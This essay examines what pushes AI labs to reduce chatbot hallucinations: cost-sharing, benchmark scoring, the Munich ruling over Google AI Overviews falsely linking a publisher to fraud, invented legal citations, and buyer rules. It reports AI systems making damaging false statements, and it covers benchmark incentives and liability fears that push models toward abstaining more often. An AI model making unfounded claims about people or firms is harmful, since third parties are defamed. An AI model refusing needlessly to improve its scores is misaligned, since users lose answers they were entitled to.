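If users bear nearly all the cost of errors and the lab captures only 5% of the value of avoiding them, abstention is the only change worthwhile for the lab. At 10%, search is worthwhile too. If the lab bore the full cost of errors, each change would be worthwhile on its own, but the benefits overlap. A model that abstains more often makes fewer errors, so increasing its size would prevent fewer.

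Even abstention can lose a lab money, because users see every refusal but notice only some errors. At a 5% share, the lab in the example gains about $4.70 from 120 extra refusals, so it loses money overall if each refusal costs it more than about 4 cents in business.

Some errors harm people who aren't customers. If a chatbot falsely calls a company a fraud, the claim hurts the company, and the user may never learn it was false. Without legal liability, the lab bears almost none of that harm.

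### Benchmarks that count wrong answers

A public test can raise the lab's share by showing buyers a difference they couldn't otherwise see. Jackson and colleagues present AA-Omniscience partly as a way to choose a model for work in a particular field. The test probably has more influence as part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite score. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0.1, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination (one minus the hallucination rate).

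Accuracy has twice the weight of hallucination rate in the index, but a lab can usually gain more by getting its model to abstain more often. If Claude Fable 5.1 answered ten more questions in every hundred correctly, at the same hallucination rate, it would gain one point. If it cut its hallucination rate from 69% to 11%, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's, it would gain 2.9 points. Post-training can achieve this reduction without a larger model.

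The formula can also lower a model's score for answering correctly instead of abstaining, because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers and so rises when abstentions are replaced by them. If Fable answered one more question in a hundred correctly instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11. Its score would fall very slightly, even though it would be more useful and make no more errors. Carbon, which has few wrong answers, would gain about 0.09 points from the same change.

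Another part of the index still rewards guessing. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index score and has no penalty for wrong answers. It contains 1,000 difficult questions, half of them about knowledge. Models take both tests without tools, so neither gives labs a reason to improve search.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions closer to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. None repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics, but some presented outdated information as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

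A larger model wouldn't know about a policy that changed after its training, so these results give labs more reason to improve search and have models state the limits of their answers than to improve recall. The benchmark is also new and small, and any effect it might have on how labs train their models is still only predicted.

### Who is liable for a false statement

Courts can hold a company responsible for harm that its customers don't notice. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, confused a German publisher with unrelated companies and linked it to subscription traps and other dishonest practices. On May 28, the Munich regional court granted the publisher and a subsidiary an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

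In LG München I (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so the legal protections for search engines and hosting services don't apply. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies, and the first source listed didn't mention the publisher. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It also found that Google could have compared the summary with its sources and didn't, even after the publisher complained. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

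The ruling concerns damage to two companies' reputations and doesn't make Google liable for every hallucination. It awards no compensation and rejects part of the companies' request. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. A few days after the ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges reasoned that users understand such results as summaries of other people's websites. The two rulings don't directly conflict because they involve different areas of law.

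The Munich court also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains about it. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews. Checking every summary for that many people would be expensive. Google could check only the ones that draw complaints fairly cheaply, but that would do little for general reliability.

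Google's system had already searched and then combined the results wrongly, so more searching wouldn't have solved this problem. The ruling gives companies a reason to check each claim against its source and withhold claims that fail. Grünecker warns that broad liability could make providers too restrictive, which would mean their models abstain more often. Better recall might have helped the model tell the companies apart, but a lab can't count on a model having learned much about a small publisher.

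By the time of the judgment, Google's summaries had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judgment doesn't explain what caused the change, and a correction for one publisher isn't evidence that the model became more reliable.

#### Invented court citations

Penalties for invented citations in court filings have usually fallen on the people who submitted them, not on the lab. The main public record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed AI use. It excludes unproven allegations.

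| Date | Cases on the tracker | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 | NPR |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |
| November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

(The figures that other outlets took from the tracker come from NPR (2025), the legal software company Vaquill AI, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.)

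*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 1,598 US cases by June 2026. That can't be right, because the tracker listed only 1,492 US cases in October. The number fits the worldwide total for mid-June.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI paid nothing. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. Such penalties affect a lab only if lawyers respond by choosing a more reliable product.

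### What buyers in law and medicine require

Courts have begun to set requirements that lawyers can pass on to their suppliers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule requiring filings to verify that the legal authorities they identify exist and are accurately cited. The rule favors search, because a product that links each citation to the actual decision helps a lawyer comply much more than a model that merely remembers more cases.

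Tools for checking legal citations already exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free connector from the nonprofit Free Law Project that lets AI assistants look up real cases. Another Free Law Project tool checks all the citations in a document against a collection of more than 18 million citations.

But looking up a case only establishes that it exists. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Hicks says a model may also cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, rely on a decision that a court has set aside, or give up an argument the client needed. Search can help prevent the first two errors if the model reads the results carefully, but avoiding the third takes legal judgment.

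Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, comes closer to what a law firm would want. It has 120 tasks, lets models use tools, and gives no credit for a task if the result contains any material hallucination. This gives a lab strong reasons to have its model check claims and leave out doubtful ones, though the test isn't part of the main index.

Artificial Analysis' indexes for particular professions offer the clearest reward for recall. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives knowledge, as measured by AA-Omniscience, a 25% weight in the finance and accounting index. The indexes weight each ability by how often a job requires it, so, like average loss, they don't reflect how much harm an error does.

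Hospitals can also use a healthcare index to compare models, but the index doesn't show that any hospital has made factual reliability a condition of purchase. The evidence for pressure from buyers is therefore weaker in medicine than in law, where a lawyer can point to a court rule. If hospitals set such conditions, they will probably ask for sourced answers, because a doctor needs to be able to check a drug interaction before acting on it. That would favor using search and abstaining when it finds no good source.

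### The case that competition is enough

Some people think labs already have good reason to pay for accuracy. A user who notices a chatbot's error can switch to a rival within minutes, so the lab may bear more of the harm from errors than it seems to.

OpenAI's marketing supports this view. When it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026, it advertised that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal, financial and other high-stakes questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI would have little reason to advertise this if it thought customers didn't care about hallucinations.

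Benchmark scores have risen too. The Decoder reported that when AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. Jackson and colleagues have since listed a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

The number of court filings with hallucinated material has also begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. Lawyers don't seem to be using AI less. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

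The tracker may still be missing some recent cases, which could explain part of the decline. Lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully after seeing colleagues fined. And an invented case is unusually easy to catch, because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look it up. Competition should work best against errors like these. It gives labs much less reason to fix a mistake that nobody notices, such as citing a real case that doesn't quite support the argument.

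Newer models don't consistently guess less than their predecessors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed much less than its predecessor, in results published about four months after AA-Omniscience came out. The timing fits the idea that the benchmark influenced Google, but Google hasn't given a reason for the change. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

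None of these changes is evidence that a lab chose a larger model or a longer pretraining run to reduce factual errors. Stronger liability or stricter buyers might lead labs to do so. In the invented example, a larger model is the last of the three changes to become profitable as the lab's share of the harm rises.
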